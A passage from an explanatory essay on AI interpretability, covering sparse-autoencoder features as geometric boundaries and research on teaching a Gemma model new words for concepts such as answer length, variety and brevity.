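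It may also be wrong to expect one feature per category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples. In the basic kind of sparse autoencoder, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all the others.

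Suppose one activation number represents the temperature of a drink. No single boundary isolates lukewarm drinks, because colder drinks lie on one side of them and hotter drinks on the other. Two features can isolate them together if one is active above 20 degrees and the other below 40, with a drink counted as lukewarm when both are active. But no set of such features that must all be active at once can isolate the drinks that are either cold or hot, because any range defined this way that includes both extremes also includes everything in between.

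*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports supporting evidence from three models, in which combinations of units matched human meanings much better than the best single unit did. We would therefore learn little from failing to find a single feature for lying, whatever the dictionary size, unless we had also tried combinations.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that matches between human concepts and features can be many-to-many. A feature that responds to both tigers and cars seems to have two meanings only because people have no word for the set that contains both.

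### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for the concepts that models use. Their premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently. Researchers who call a unit a "sentiment neuron" tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. A good word is also general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and able to combine with other words. Their main precedent is an earlier chess study, in which Kim and other researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players didn't have and taught them to four top grandmasters.

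To teach a model a new word, researchers add a token to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents that token in the model's input. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the word with two answers, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. Because the rest of the model doesn't change, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

They tried this on a Gemma model with three words:

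- The first replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. With the ordinary word, the model never met the limits on the test questions, and with the new one it often did.
- The second asked for variety. The model had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within n tries with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.
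- The third stood for the model's own idea of a good answer. Gemma rated several of its answers to each question, and the training pairs consisted of the best-rated and the worst-rated. Answers to requests for an "extremely good" response, with the new word in place of "good", averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own ratings. Requests for an "extremely not good" response averaged 3.2, although the training had never included "not".

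Length and variety are human concepts that the model learned. Only the third word stands for a concept of the model's that humans might learn, and it made a modest difference.

A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

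The model could also describe, to some extent, what the new words meant, though its training had included no descriptions. It described answers of the "wrong" type as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such explanations, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the new word. Long descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first single-word synonym closed 25%.

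When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included an odd one, "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. That may overstate the difference between models and people, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also leave things out.

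The concept with the least obvious name in English was "an answer that Gemini finds more probable than its usual one". When the prompt used a new word for it, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. This is better evidence that new words can be useful, because people would struggle to describe the concept.

### Old words and several vocabularies

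One objection to new words is that they are unnecessary if people can explain them in existing words, and otherwise only label something people still don't understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They also accept that a description in existing words may always be possible, but they expect it to be long and awkward. Someone who had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house" would struggle to talk about houseboats.

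With those concessions, the argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. New words may make communication more efficient without being necessary for understanding. The follow-up results also support this weaker claim, because long descriptions in plain English controlled the model nearly as well as the new words did. However, people had chosen the concepts tested, and for one of them, frequent use of the word "like", the description did much worse than the new word (32% compared with 103%). In Othello, human and machine categories did differ, but the researchers could describe the machine's categories with the existing words "mine" and "yours".

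Pluralists would also question whether people and models need a single shared vocabulary. Both descriptions of the Othello board work. Interventions based on the nonlinear probe for colours left 0.12 errors on average, almost as few as those based on "mine" and "yours". Colours are better for describing the game to a spectator, but "mine" and "yours" are better for tracing the computation, since simple addition is enough to change the model's representation of the board and some attention heads attend only to one player's moves.

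Similarly, a small dictionary may be better for testing whether a model has any general representation of deception, and a large one for distinguishing a cover story from an omission. Interventions on features from the two dictionaries would still have to give consistent results. If deleting the general feature left every specific kind of deception unchanged, that feature would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour, however well its name fitted the texts that activate it.
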